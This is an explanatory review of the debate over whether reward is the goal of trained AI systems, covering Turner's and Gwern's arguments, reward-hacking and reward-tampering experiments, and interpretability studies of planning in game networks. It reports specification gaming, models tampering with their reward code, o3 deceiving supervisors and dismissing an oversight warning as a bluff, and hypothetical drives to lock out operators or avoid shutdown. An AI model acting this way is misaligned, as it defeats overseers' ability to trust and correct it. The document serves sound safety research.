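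In the post's simulations, reasoning about reward eventually became dominant if training covered enough different tasks, even when such reasoning was rare at first, though it then took more tasks. This outcome also depended on assuming that reasoning about reward gives better results on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as specific skills do. The model further assumes that thinking about the scoring has no penalty, and that task-specific skill doesn't help a system that reasons about reward. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic and suggests experiments to check them. It gives a reason why training on chess alone might have different results from training on thousands of varied tasks, but no evidence of how large the difference is.

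### Drives that the argument leaves in place

Turner's other answer to the selection argument relies on instrumental convergence. Suppose the robot cares about putting trash away, clears 20 pieces a day and has 100 days of work ahead. It will clear 2,000 pieces if it leaves the button alone, but at most 140 if it starts pressing the button and after a week cares only about pressing it. A robot that can predict this will refuse to press the button. Turner expected the same reasoning to hold for most goals an agent might learn, and thought it explained why most people don't want to become drug addicts.

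This is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot that protects its utility function, applied to a goal that came from training. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, added in a footnote that the AI would probably want control of the button after all, to make sure nobody used it to change its values in a way it wouldn't endorse. He called this convergent power-seeking, as opposed to reward-seeking.

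Two robots might therefore lock their operator out of the control room for different reasons. A robot that wants reward would do it to press the button, and a robot that wants to clear trash would do it to stop anyone else from pressing the button. Offering to disconnect the button permanently would help tell them apart. The robot that wants reward should refuse, and the one that wants to clear trash should accept if the operator has no other way to change its values.

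One can therefore deny that reward is the goal and still expect derived drives. An agent that doesn't want reward has no reason to seek survival for the sake of future reward, but it may still seek survival for the sake of whatever it does want. To rule out derived drives altogether, one would have to show that trained policies contain only habits and never compare outcomes. Turner did advise researchers to think of trained agents as carrying out behaviour that earlier reinforcement produced. But the robot in his argument has a goal that extends into the future, predicts how its own values would change, and chooses accordingly. Turner assumes that an intelligent agent can do these things, but gives no evidence that training on reward produces these abilities.

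### Reward hacking

Language models often get high scores without doing what their developers wanted, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model that should write a working program may instead write in the answers that the tests expect. Many people asked Turner whether reward hacking proved him wrong, and he answered in a second essay on December 19, 2025.

Turner argued that "reward hacking" covers two different things. In *specification gaming*, a system meets the letter of the scoring rule in a way its designers didn't intend, as when a model writes in the expected answers. In *reward optimization*, a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. He wrote that nearly all observed reward hacking was specification gaming, about which the 2022 essay had made no prediction.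 In an earlier forum comment on reward-hacking results from OpenAI, posted as TurnTrout, he had similarly said that the AI was optimizing for things like passing the tests. He also objected to comparing AIs with people who already want money, because an AI does not start out wanting reward.

Some cases are hard to classify. Readers of the second essay discussed an AI that was supposed to make a program run faster but instead overwrote the timer so that it showed zero. One reader thought this looked like an attack on the reward itself. Another replied that the timer only supplies information to the reward function, as a camera might, and that the AI had not changed the function.

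A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. Turner saw four possible explanations for a model writing that it should do something to get a higher reward. The model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about how AIs think, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward itself.

Turner withdrew one of his earlier arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only early in training, before the system had learned that reward existed. People similarly come to value friends and hobbies long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But a language model is first trained to predict huge amounts of text, so it has already learned what reward is when reinforcement learning begins. Training can therefore reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. Turner had said in 2022 that he hadn't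 analysed such systems.

For this and other reasons, he now considered reward optimization more likely than before. Models might also have learned from their reading that smart AIs pursue reward, and then behave accordingly. And it seemed easier than he had once thought to train a model to put reward first on purpose. He still expected that it would not happen spontaneously, and set out what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a result about a system that met three conditions:

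- It chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, in many different contexts.
- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, with no instruction to maximize reward and no training on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

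A second prediction is that reinforcement learning alone is not responsible for the behaviour. It would be wrong if such a result also appeared in a model that had read nothing about AI, if the behaviour persisted after stereotypes about badly behaved AIs were removed, or if a credible analysis traced it to the training itself.

### An experiment on reward tampering

Turner's main evidence was an experiment at Anthropic that Denison and colleagues described in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained language models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. Early tasks rewarded flattery, such as agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, a model could alter a checklist to hide that it hadn't finished its work. The researchers then tested the models on a task kept out of training, in which a model could edit the code that computed its own reward.

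According to Turner, a model tampered with its reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about one in 4,000. He took this as support for his view, because the researchers had led the model towards tampering step by step and the reward function was plainly open to change, yet the model almost always left it alone.

The result also shows the limit of the argument about untried actions. None of the training tasks had rewarded a model for rewriting its reward function, yet some models did it after learning other ways to cheat. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of 19 studies. They note that tampering occurred in less than 1% of trials, but that neither retraining the models not to cheat nor training them to be harmless got rid of it. They add that the series of tasks was artificial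 and might have no counterpart in ordinary training. They rate the study as "weakly plausible" evidence of reward hacking, their term for positive evidence with important limitations.

One in 4,000 is far below the 70% in Turner's prediction, so the experiment did not produce a reliable reward optimizer. But it tested only for tampering with the scoring code. A model could also choose its actions to score well without touching that code, and Turner acknowledged that there was no experimental data on this kind of reward optimization.

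### Evidence from the training of o3

Several studies in 2026 began to fill this gap by examining versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that the company saved during reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. In March, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI reported that as this training went on, o3 reasoned more about how its tasks were scored or monitored and searched more often for a presumed grading program. The trend also appeared on a task where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning did not explain it. Successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout this training, so the trend did not simply reflect more cheating.

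*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test on the same model. A user asks for either an odd or an even number, while a hint in the prompt suggests that the other kind will get a higher reward. A late version of o3 followed the hint more often than an early one. It also followed hints that mentioned a "score" or "grade", but not hints with words like "cost" or "loss". The late version sometimes followed the hint even after a clear instruction not to, and after a warning that a person would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it reasoned that the warning was probably a bluff.

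The model may treat a hint in the prompt as part of a test, however, and respond according to what the testers seem to want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to avoid this by changing the model's beliefs. They made two copies of each version of o3 and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the company's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the two preferences are swapped. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate.

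Each copy then received a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which a model could falsify records, showed the same pattern.

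Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions of the model followed the grader more strongly when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or invented EU laws. The model's behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which suggests that it had not just become more responsive to authorities in general. In a separate comparison, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests followed the grader's supposed preferences much more than the original did. On one style choice, the average shift in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

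This resembles the devaluation test. The researchers changed what the model believed the grader wanted, and its behaviour changed without any new reward for that behaviour. A fixed habit of breaking promises or using double quotation marks would not have changed. However, the results come from a single training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the rise was weaker or uncertain in some task sets. The documents may also have had side effects, such as drawing attention to honesty.

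The findings are evidence against a strong reading of the 2022 essay, in which thoughts about reward have little influence on what trained systems do. They don't meet the conditions of Turner's prediction, however. The late version of o3 usually gave up the task when it believed that the grader preferred honesty, which comes close to choosing reward over the task. But it did not try to alter the reward signal, and the tests did not cover the wide range of situations that the prediction requires.

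There is also some evidence of the kind the causal test calls for. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed it during training, the model behaved differently and got less reward, so the representation was helping to produce the rewarded behaviour.

Such results don't show why a model seeks the grader's approval. It might seek approval for its own sake or to prevent changes to some other goal. In the second case, approval-seeking would itself be a derived drive. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of its writers says researchers cannot yet tell which explanation is correct for this version of o3.

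## The reply that reinforcement can build a planner

One can accept Turner's account of how reward changes a policy without concluding, as some readers did, that systems trained by reward neither plan nor pursue reward. The clearest counterexample is a system that engineers programmed to plan.

### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. AlphaZero combines a trained neural network with a search procedure that its engineers wrote. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value v that estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.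 The search uses the rules of the game to work out which positions a sequence of moves would lead to.

The search builds a tree of positions in many passes. Each pass starts at the current position s and moves down the tree, at every step taking the move a given by

argmax [ Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)) ]

"Argmax" means the move for which the expression in brackets is largest. Q(s,a) is the average value that earlier passes found after move a, and P(s,a) is the probability that the network gives the move. N(s) counts the visits to the position, and N(s,a) counts how many of them tried the move. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, although *AlphaViT* (2024) notes that c grows slowly during the search in the original AlphaZero. The second term is large for moves that have a high probability but that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries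 them more often.

When a pass reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and scores it. If the game has ended at that position, the score is the result under the rules, which is 1, 0 or −1. Otherwise, the score is the network's estimate v. The search then uses the score to update the averages and counts along the path.

Suppose c is 1 and the network gives a capture a probability of 80% and a quiet move 20%. After nine passes, the capture has had eight visits with an average value of 0.3, and the quiet move has had one with a value of 0.2. The capture's total is 0.3 + 0.8 × 3/9 ≈ 0.57, and the quiet move's is 0.2 + 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.5, so the next pass tries the capture again. Later passes find a strong reply to it. After 100 passes, the capture has had 80 visits and averages only 0.1, while the quiet move has had 20 and averages 0.3. The totals are now about 0.20 and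 0.40, so the next pass tries the quiet move. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, so with enough further passes it will reject the capture, despite the network's higher probability for it.

In training, AlphaZero makes 800 search passes before each move. Once a game is over, training moves the network's value estimates v towards the result z by reducing the squared error (z − v)². It also moves the network's move probabilities towards the share of visits that each move received in the search. The network therefore learns its move probabilities by copying the search, whereas in REINFORCE reward scales the change to an action's probability. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that copying helps because the search concentrates its visits on the moves with the highest values, and so tends to improve on the network's first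 guess. The next search then starts from a better guess.

Within the game, AlphaZero is therefore an explicit planner. Its engineers gave it the rules, but a planner can also use a model learned in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how MuZero, a later system, runs a similar search over positions that its own networks predict.

### Gwern and Turner on what AlphaZero pursues

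Turner's essay covers only model-free policy gradient methods, so it leaves AlphaZero out. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, mocked this exception as so broad that it leaves little of the essay's argument, since people plan and advanced AI systems presumably will too.

Turner replied that reward isn't the optimization target even in AlphaZero. The search relies on value estimates that the network learned from past results. The whole system might therefore pursue something that accompanied reward in training, such as winning, capturing pieces or a stranger goal. He said he would agree with Gwern if most of the system's power came from searching over reward directly.

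Gwern answered that the network is only a cache, which stores results so the search doesn't have to work them out again, and that adding a cache to a function doesn't change what the function computes. A long enough search would follow every line of play to its end, where the rules give the true score, so the network's errors would no longer affect the result. Gwern also pointed out that programs of this type give up pieces or territory to make a win safer when they are ahead, and take big risks when they are behind. A program that valued captures for their own sake would have no reason to do this.

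This dispute is partly about words. Reward in chess is 1 for a win, so searching for the highest expected reward and searching for the best expected result lead to the same moves. Turner calls winning a correlate of reward, while Gwern calls it the reward. Winning and reward differ only if the program can get the 1 without winning, for instance by writing a false result into the training file, and AlphaZero's search contains no such action. The sacrifices are good evidence that these programs don't aim for captures, but they can't show whether a program would choose a recorded 1 over an actual win.

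Gwern and Turner also have a factual disagreement about how much a search of practical length corrects the network. *The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020) notes that a close relative of AlphaZero's selection rule picks only the best moves as the length of the search approaches infinity. A real search stops far short of that. If every position offers 30 legal moves, there are 30 + 900 = 930 positions within two moves of the current one, which is too many for 800 passes to add. Almost every score comes from the network until the end of the game is near.

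Silver and colleagues point out that the search averages over many of the network's estimates, so errors tend to cancel out. But this helps only when some estimates are too high and others too low. If the network overrated every position in which it had an extra knight, the average would also be too high. Training also corrects errors, because the network lowers its estimate for a type of position that keeps leading to losses, but this is only reliable for the kinds of positions that come up in self-play.

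A version of the devaluation test would separate the contributions of search and network. Suppose the operator reverses the scores that the search gives to finished games, so that being checkmated counts as 1, and leaves the network unchanged. Near the end of a game, where many passes of the search reach checkmate, AlphaZero should steer towards its own defeat at once, which fits Gwern's description. In the opening it should keep building strong positions, which fits Turner's, because its moves there depend on the network's stored estimates, and only further training would change those.

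### A bandit whose levers swap

Gwern's second reply addresses Turner's narrower claim about model-free methods, which the AlphaZero example does not. Gwern argues that such a method can train a network that then learns from reward by its own procedure. The example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers.

The first example is a network with no inputs and no memory, trained by REINFORCE to choose between two levers. Only the left lever gives a reward, and the network comes to choose it 99% of the time. Training then stops, and the levers' rewards are swapped. The network keeps choosing left because it has no way to receive information about the swap.

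Even if training resumes, the habit fades slowly. With a baseline of zero, an unrewarded pull causes no update, so the network learns nothing until it chooses right, which takes 100 pulls on average. With the learning rate of 0.1 used earlier, that first reward raises the probability of choosing right from 1% to only about 1.2%.

A recurrent network, which carries numbers forward from one step to the next, can be trained while the levers swap repeatedly, with its previous choices and their rewards among its inputs. Its parameters stay frozen after training. When the levers swap again, the network chooses the previously rewarded lever a few more times, gets nothing, and switches to the other.

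Probability theory explains why a few failures are enough to justify switching levers. Suppose the better lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and that experience so far makes it 99% likely that left is better. A failure on the left lever is four times as likely if left has become the worse one, so each failure divides the odds in favour of left by four. The odds start at 99:1 and fall to about 25:1, 6:1, 1.5:1 and 0.4:1, so after the fourth failure right is the better choice. A network doesn't have to calculate these odds, but training rewards it for acting as if it did.

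### The experiments behind the example

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained small recurrent networks in this way with a model-free method. In one experiment, a network trained on 20,000 episodes, each with a new pair of levers whose payoffs stayed fixed for 100 pulls. The researchers then froze the parameters and tested the network on 300 new episodes. It did better than two standard bandit algorithms but worse than the optimal method. When the reward was not among its inputs, the network performed at chance. In another experiment, the payoffs changed during each episode, and the network adjusted faster in episodes where they changed often.

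Wang and colleagues also describe a maze experiment that shows what memory contributes. The goal moved to a new place in every episode. A recurrent network took about 100 steps to find it the first time and about 30 on later visits, while a network that received only the current image did not get any faster.

The closest match to Gwern's swap comes from neuroscience. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, gave mice and recurrent networks a choice between two sides with different chances of reward, such as 0.6 and 0.1. The chances changed every 60 to 80 trials without any signal. The trained networks shifted towards the side that had recently given more reward, even though their parameters stayed fixed throughout each session of 500 trials. In the mice, blocking changes to the connections between neurons in one frontal area of the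 brain impaired improvement from session to session, but trained mice could still adjust from trial to trial.

Model-free training can therefore produce a policy that takes reward as an input and, without further training, changes its choices to get more of it. Turner's 2022 essay didn't rule this out, since it allowed that a network might come to care about reward. But the result does show that even if reward only adjusts the policy, the finished policy can still respond to reward.

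The bandit experiments are much weaker evidence of planning. Pulling a lever doesn't lead to a new situation, so there is nothing to look ahead to. Gwern noted that a one-line rule could replace the trained network by keeping the last choice while the rewards add up to more than five and switching otherwise. Both the rule and the network switch levers only after failures, whereas a planner can act on news of the swap before pulling a lever. Gwern expects a recurrent network to use such news too if training includes it as an input, but a table with two entries could do the same.

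An optimal player in simple versions of these games needs only to remember how often each lever has produced a reward and how often it has not. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared such players with recurrent networks they had trained by policy gradient. The networks earned almost exactly as much reward as the optimal players. The researchers could also translate the internal states of either kind of player into those of the other with little error. On the bandit tasks, however, the states of untrained networks often matched about as well, so that part of the result gives little evidence about what training had built.

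Another experiment by Wang and colleagues is closer to the question of drives. The network had five pulls on a machine with eleven levers. One of the first ten levers paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which lever paid 5, so a payout of 0.2 meant lever two. The trained network pulled the eleventh lever first, then used its other four pulls on the lever that paid 5. On average, the first pull brought 0.55, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the other ten levers, but all five pulls together brought 20.55.

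The informative lever was the same one in every training episode, and training reinforced pulling it because large rewards followed. The behaviour therefore fails the novelty test, and reinforcement is enough to explain it, though someone who saw only the finished network might conclude that it had worked out that information is useful. The result does show that model-free training can teach a policy to give up immediate reward for a means of getting reward later.

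Wang and colleagues also tried a version of the two-stage task that Akam and colleagues had studied. Their network's choices fitted the pattern that psychologists associate with planning, but they suspected that it worked without looking ahead, as Akam and colleagues had described. The probabilities linking first choices to second-stage states never changed between episodes, so a fixed rule would have been enough. They cited a 2007 study by Ilin and colleagues as a better sign of learned planning. In that study, recurrent networks trained on random mazes approximated dynamic programming, a method that computes the best route to a goal by building on the solutions for positions closer to it.

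More recent work suggests that habit and look-ahead may not be the only options. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to find rewards in small grids and branching mazes. Before acting in a new environment, it received a record of another agent's exploration. In the grids, it often went directly to a reward that appeared just once in the record. When the record contained only a roundabout route, it took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices.

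Fang and Rajan then examined the network's internal computation and found that it had stored partial results in its memory while reading the record, then used them when it had to choose. This is neither standard model-free learning nor standard planning. It shows that a network can find a new route without a step-by-step search at the moment of choice. However, these networks learned from examples of the best action instead of reward, so they can't show what reward would have produced.

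### Learned optimizers and their goals

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) concludes from work on such systems that, with enough data and computation, a slow learner can acquire "an entire reasoning procedure". If that procedure compares possible plans and picks the best by some measure, training has produced an optimizer. That year, Evan Hubinger and colleagues called such a learned system a *mesa-optimizer* and stressed that its objective may differ from the one the training process optimizes.

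Training on varied tasks gives some reason to expect learned planners. A grid of 25 squares has 25 × 24 = 600 combinations of a starting square and a different goal. A network could store a first step for each, but it would need a new set of 600 if the walls moved. A procedure that finds routes from a map would handle every layout. But it takes computation each time, so stored answers may do just as well if the same few situations keep coming up. Whether training finds the more economical solution also depends on the network's design and on how easily small adjustments lead to that solution.

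Gwern, like Turner, appeals to evolution, but as proof that a process without planning can build a planner. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced people who look ahead in a game of Go because they want to win. Gwern's argument is compatible with Turner's point that people don't pursue what selection favoured. Together, the two arguments describe a system that plans to achieve something other than reward.

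The planner's goals are harder to predict. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from December 2025, treats this as a question of which motivations training would select. On this view, motivations spread if they lead to behaviour that gets the system reinforced or chosen.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several motives directed at reward or at being selected. A system might care about the reward for the current episode. It might care only about the return that training uses to reinforce its current action, which is the sum of later rewards, with more distant ones counting for less. Or it might want influence over the work AI systems do after training, and so want developers to choose it for deployment, even when that means giving up reward. The post doesn't count a habit of writing the expected answers into faulty tests as a motive of this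 type.

These motives differ in whether they give a network a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose each chess game is one episode and the operator plans a shutdown between two games. A network that cares only about reward in the current game has no reason to postpone the shutdown, but one that wants influence after training does, if it meets the other conditions for deriving that act. Both might play identical chess until then, so which motive training selects would also depend on which one the network happened to form first and how easily the network could represent it.

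### Developers select too

The researchers who design training algorithms are also a source of selection. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a reply to Turner's essay, agrees that a policy trained by current methods doesn't necessarily act to maximize reward. But it points out that the researchers do pursue high reward. They compare algorithms, keep those whose policies score well, and look for methods that work across many tasks with little data and computing power.

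Dreamer is a general-purpose reinforcement learning method whose designers worked hard to get high scores. The post's guess is that a policy Dreamer trained to find cheese in a maze would therefore look more like a maximizer of its reward function than one from researchers who only needed a policy good enough to study. One commenter agreed that selection by developers deserved attention but thought it probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward.

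Developers who see only scores can't tell a policy whose goal is reward from one whose goal is cheese. But if they select policies by testing them on new mazes, they will reject those that follow a fixed sequence of turns and keep those that can work out a route. The reply is therefore a stronger reason to expect planning, or something that does the same job, than to expect reward to be the goal.

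The post also describes how a system could pursue a high score as a means to another goal. In its example, alien scientists train a human captive to predict their texts, and after every mistake they operate on the captive's brain to make the right answer more likely. They carelessly leave the answer key in view, and the captive copies from it, perhaps with a few deliberate errors, to avoid surgery and end the training. A commenter objected that the captive has goals before training begins, whereas an AI has none. The objection is strong for a network that starts from random parameters, but weaker for one that acquires a goal early and then goes through much more training. Such a network would still have to understand the training process and predict how the updates would change it.

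Training can also turn a planner's choices into habits. Gwern observed that engineers often train a policy to copy the choices of a planner that takes much more computation to run. AlphaZero's network, for example, learns to reproduce the results of its search. Without the search, the network can still propose a move after a single pass through its layers. Researchers can't tell from the training method or the move whether those layers look ahead, so they have to examine the computation inside the network.

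## Whether trained game networks look ahead

If a network looks ahead, it should have an internal record of its later moves while it chooses the current one, and changing that record should change the current move. Researchers have looked for such records in chess networks and in networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The Sokoban results are more relevant to the dispute because those networks learned from reward by a policy gradient method, the kind of training that Turner's essay covers.

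### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In the usual training setup, the reward is −0.1 for each step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the puzzle.

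Most of the research concerns a recurrent network called DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Researchers usually study a version that has three layers and runs them three times before each action. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid and carries them over from step to step. The network became good at the game without being given the rules or a search program, and it solved more puzzles when researchers made it wait a few steps before its first move. That suggests planning, but the wait might also help a network that relies on habits and needs several passes to settle on an action.

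Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore examined the stored numbers. They counted a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To find plans they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train separately to read information out of a network. For each square, a probe took the 32 numbers g that the network stored there and computed a score

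l_k = w_k · g

for each of five answers k. The answers were that the next box to leave the square will go up, down, left or right, or that no box will leave it again. The vector w_k holds 32 weights, and the probe gives the answer with the highest score. Another probe predicted how the player would next step onto the square.

Such a probe has only 160 weights, far too few to solve a puzzle by itself. Probes that received the board instead of the network's stored numbers did much worse, so the network had evidently computed much of the answer.

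When the answers are drawn on the board as arrows, most of the arrows link up into routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one puzzle, the network replaced an obvious route with a longer one because the obvious route was impossible. In another, it switched a box to a different target. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps at the start, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately as the wait went on.

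Arrows that predict behaviour could still be a by-product of some other process that controls it. To check, Bush and colleagues made 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could be pushed along either. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. They then edited the numbers at certain squares by adding the probe's weights, so that g became g + w_k. On the short route they added the weights for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the weights for the direction that leads into it.

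The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of the puzzles, depending on which layer the researchers edited. Edits of similar size based on random probes did this in about 30%. Boxes were harder to redirect. Editing the first, second and third layers worked in 56%, 73% and 81% of puzzles, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% for the random edits. This is good evidence by the standard of the causal test, because the researchers predicted a specific change in behaviour and produced it by changing the plan.

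*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used difficult puzzles from a standard collection. The researchers' probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Changing a box's planned direction changed the network's action to match in 49% of cases. Many of the failed edits would have trapped a box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious trap, the figure rose to 82.5%. If they imposed a poor plan and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

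Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of their network after every million steps of early training. The more accurately probes could read a plan from a copy, the more extra puzzles that copy solved when given time to wait. The plans and the benefit from waiting seem to have developed together.

### How the network builds a route

A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traces the arrows to 59 of the network's 96 channels, which store parts of routes. Each channel holds one number per square. A high value in a "box right" channel, for instance, means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what the 59 route channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still lowered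 it by 41.3%, so the difference in the number of channels doesn't explain the gap.

The network starts a route by marking a few squares next to the boxes, the targets and the player. Small filters then copy each mark one square further in the same direction, or turn it if the way ahead is blocked. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters pass back along the route until the route disappears. If two routes for the same box remain, the direction with the higher value suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

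The filters encode the fact that pushing a box to the right moves it one square to the right. Model-free training has therefore built part of a model of the game into the network. The procedure also works on boards larger than the 10-by-10 ones used in training. After the researchers strengthened the filters by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 puzzle, which it could not have done with a stored collection of routes.

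Whether this counts as search depends on how strictly one defines search. Under the 2024 study's definition, a network searches only if it generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and chooses the one with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this. They found no record of a separate value for each plan, and waiting did not help more on puzzles where a standard search program has to examine more positions. In 2025, they described the values in the route channels as something like a score for each action, and called the network a mesa-optimizer.

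They also found that this score differs from the training reward. Every step reduces the reward, but the values in the channels don't fall as a route gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects box and target sooner and then suppresses the longer one. Suppose a box could reach a target in 6 pushes or in 10. An explicit planner that used the reward would compare penalties of 0.6 and 1.0. In the network, the longer route can connect first if something delays the shorter one. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

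This fits both Turner's claim that a policy need not pursue reward and Gwern's claim that reinforcement can build a planner. The mismatch is harmless here, since the network still acts to put boxes on targets. The network's design may also have helped it learn to plan. It stores separate numbers for each square and applies the same filters everywhere, which suits a game on a grid. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of a more common design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they left open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

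### How Leela's policy network learned

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a programmed tree search. To study learned look-ahead, researchers switch off the search and examine the part of the network that proposes moves. This policy network chooses a move in a single pass through its layers, yet it is rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

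Unlike the Sokoban networks, it learned as AlphaZero's network does, by copying the search. The target for each move m is its share π(m) of the search's visits, and training adjusts the network's own probabilities p(m) to reduce the cross-entropy

−Σ π(m) log p(m)

which is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, a description of the network design that Leela uses, call this supervised training, which means learning from examples of the desired output.

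Suppose the search visits a knight sacrifice 720 times and a quiet rook move 80 times, so the targets are 90% and 10%. The network gives the sacrifice 30% and the rook move 70%. If the scores of the two moves are the parameters and the learning rate is 0.1, one update raises the sacrifice's score by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.06. Unlike a REINFORCE update, this one raises the score whether the engine wins or loses the game. The result affects Leela's move probabilities mainly through the network's value estimates, which guide later searches.

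Any look-ahead inside this network therefore shows that a network can learn search by imitating a planner that people programmed, and is much weaker evidence that search arises from reward. Imitation does favor look-ahead, because in a sharp position the number of visits the planner gives a move depends on what happens several moves later.

### Looking for later moves in chess puzzles

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a 15-layer version of this network, trained on searches that an earlier network had guided. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They removed the puzzles that Leela's network got wrong and those that a weaker network could solve, since simple rules might be enough to solve the easier ones. About 22,500 remained.

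In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network receives only the starting position. The knight move doesn't involve h4, so if information stored at h4 affects the choice of that move, the network is probably taking the later rook move into account.

The researchers tested this by activation patching. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered the network's choice but had little effect on a weaker network. They then reran the network on the original position, replacing the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. Replacing the numbers for the square where White's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in layer 10. Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a fall of 1.88 takes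 a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect at any other square averaged 0.55, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move would land.

Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that seems to carry the information back. An attention head, a part of a transformer that moves information between positions, has 4,096 entries in this network, one for each pair of squares. In one head, they set the entry linking the landing square of White's second move to that of the first to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

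A probe could predict the player's second move, two turns ahead, with 92% accuracy, compared with only 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random parameters. The accuracy is this high partly because the researchers kept only puzzles that had one best line and that the network solved, so the figure applies to tactical positions of this kind and not to chess in general.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looked for signs of later moves. It found signs of the fifth move, counting both sides' moves, and faint signs of the seventh, which is the player's own fourth. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy, but still did better than on a random network. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified also appeared to carry information back from these later moves.

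Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per position, so they could not say whether the network compares several. Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two moves a probability of about one half. When Cruz disturbed the square of the player's later move in one line, the first move of the other line often became more likely, as one would expect if the network weighs where both lines lead.

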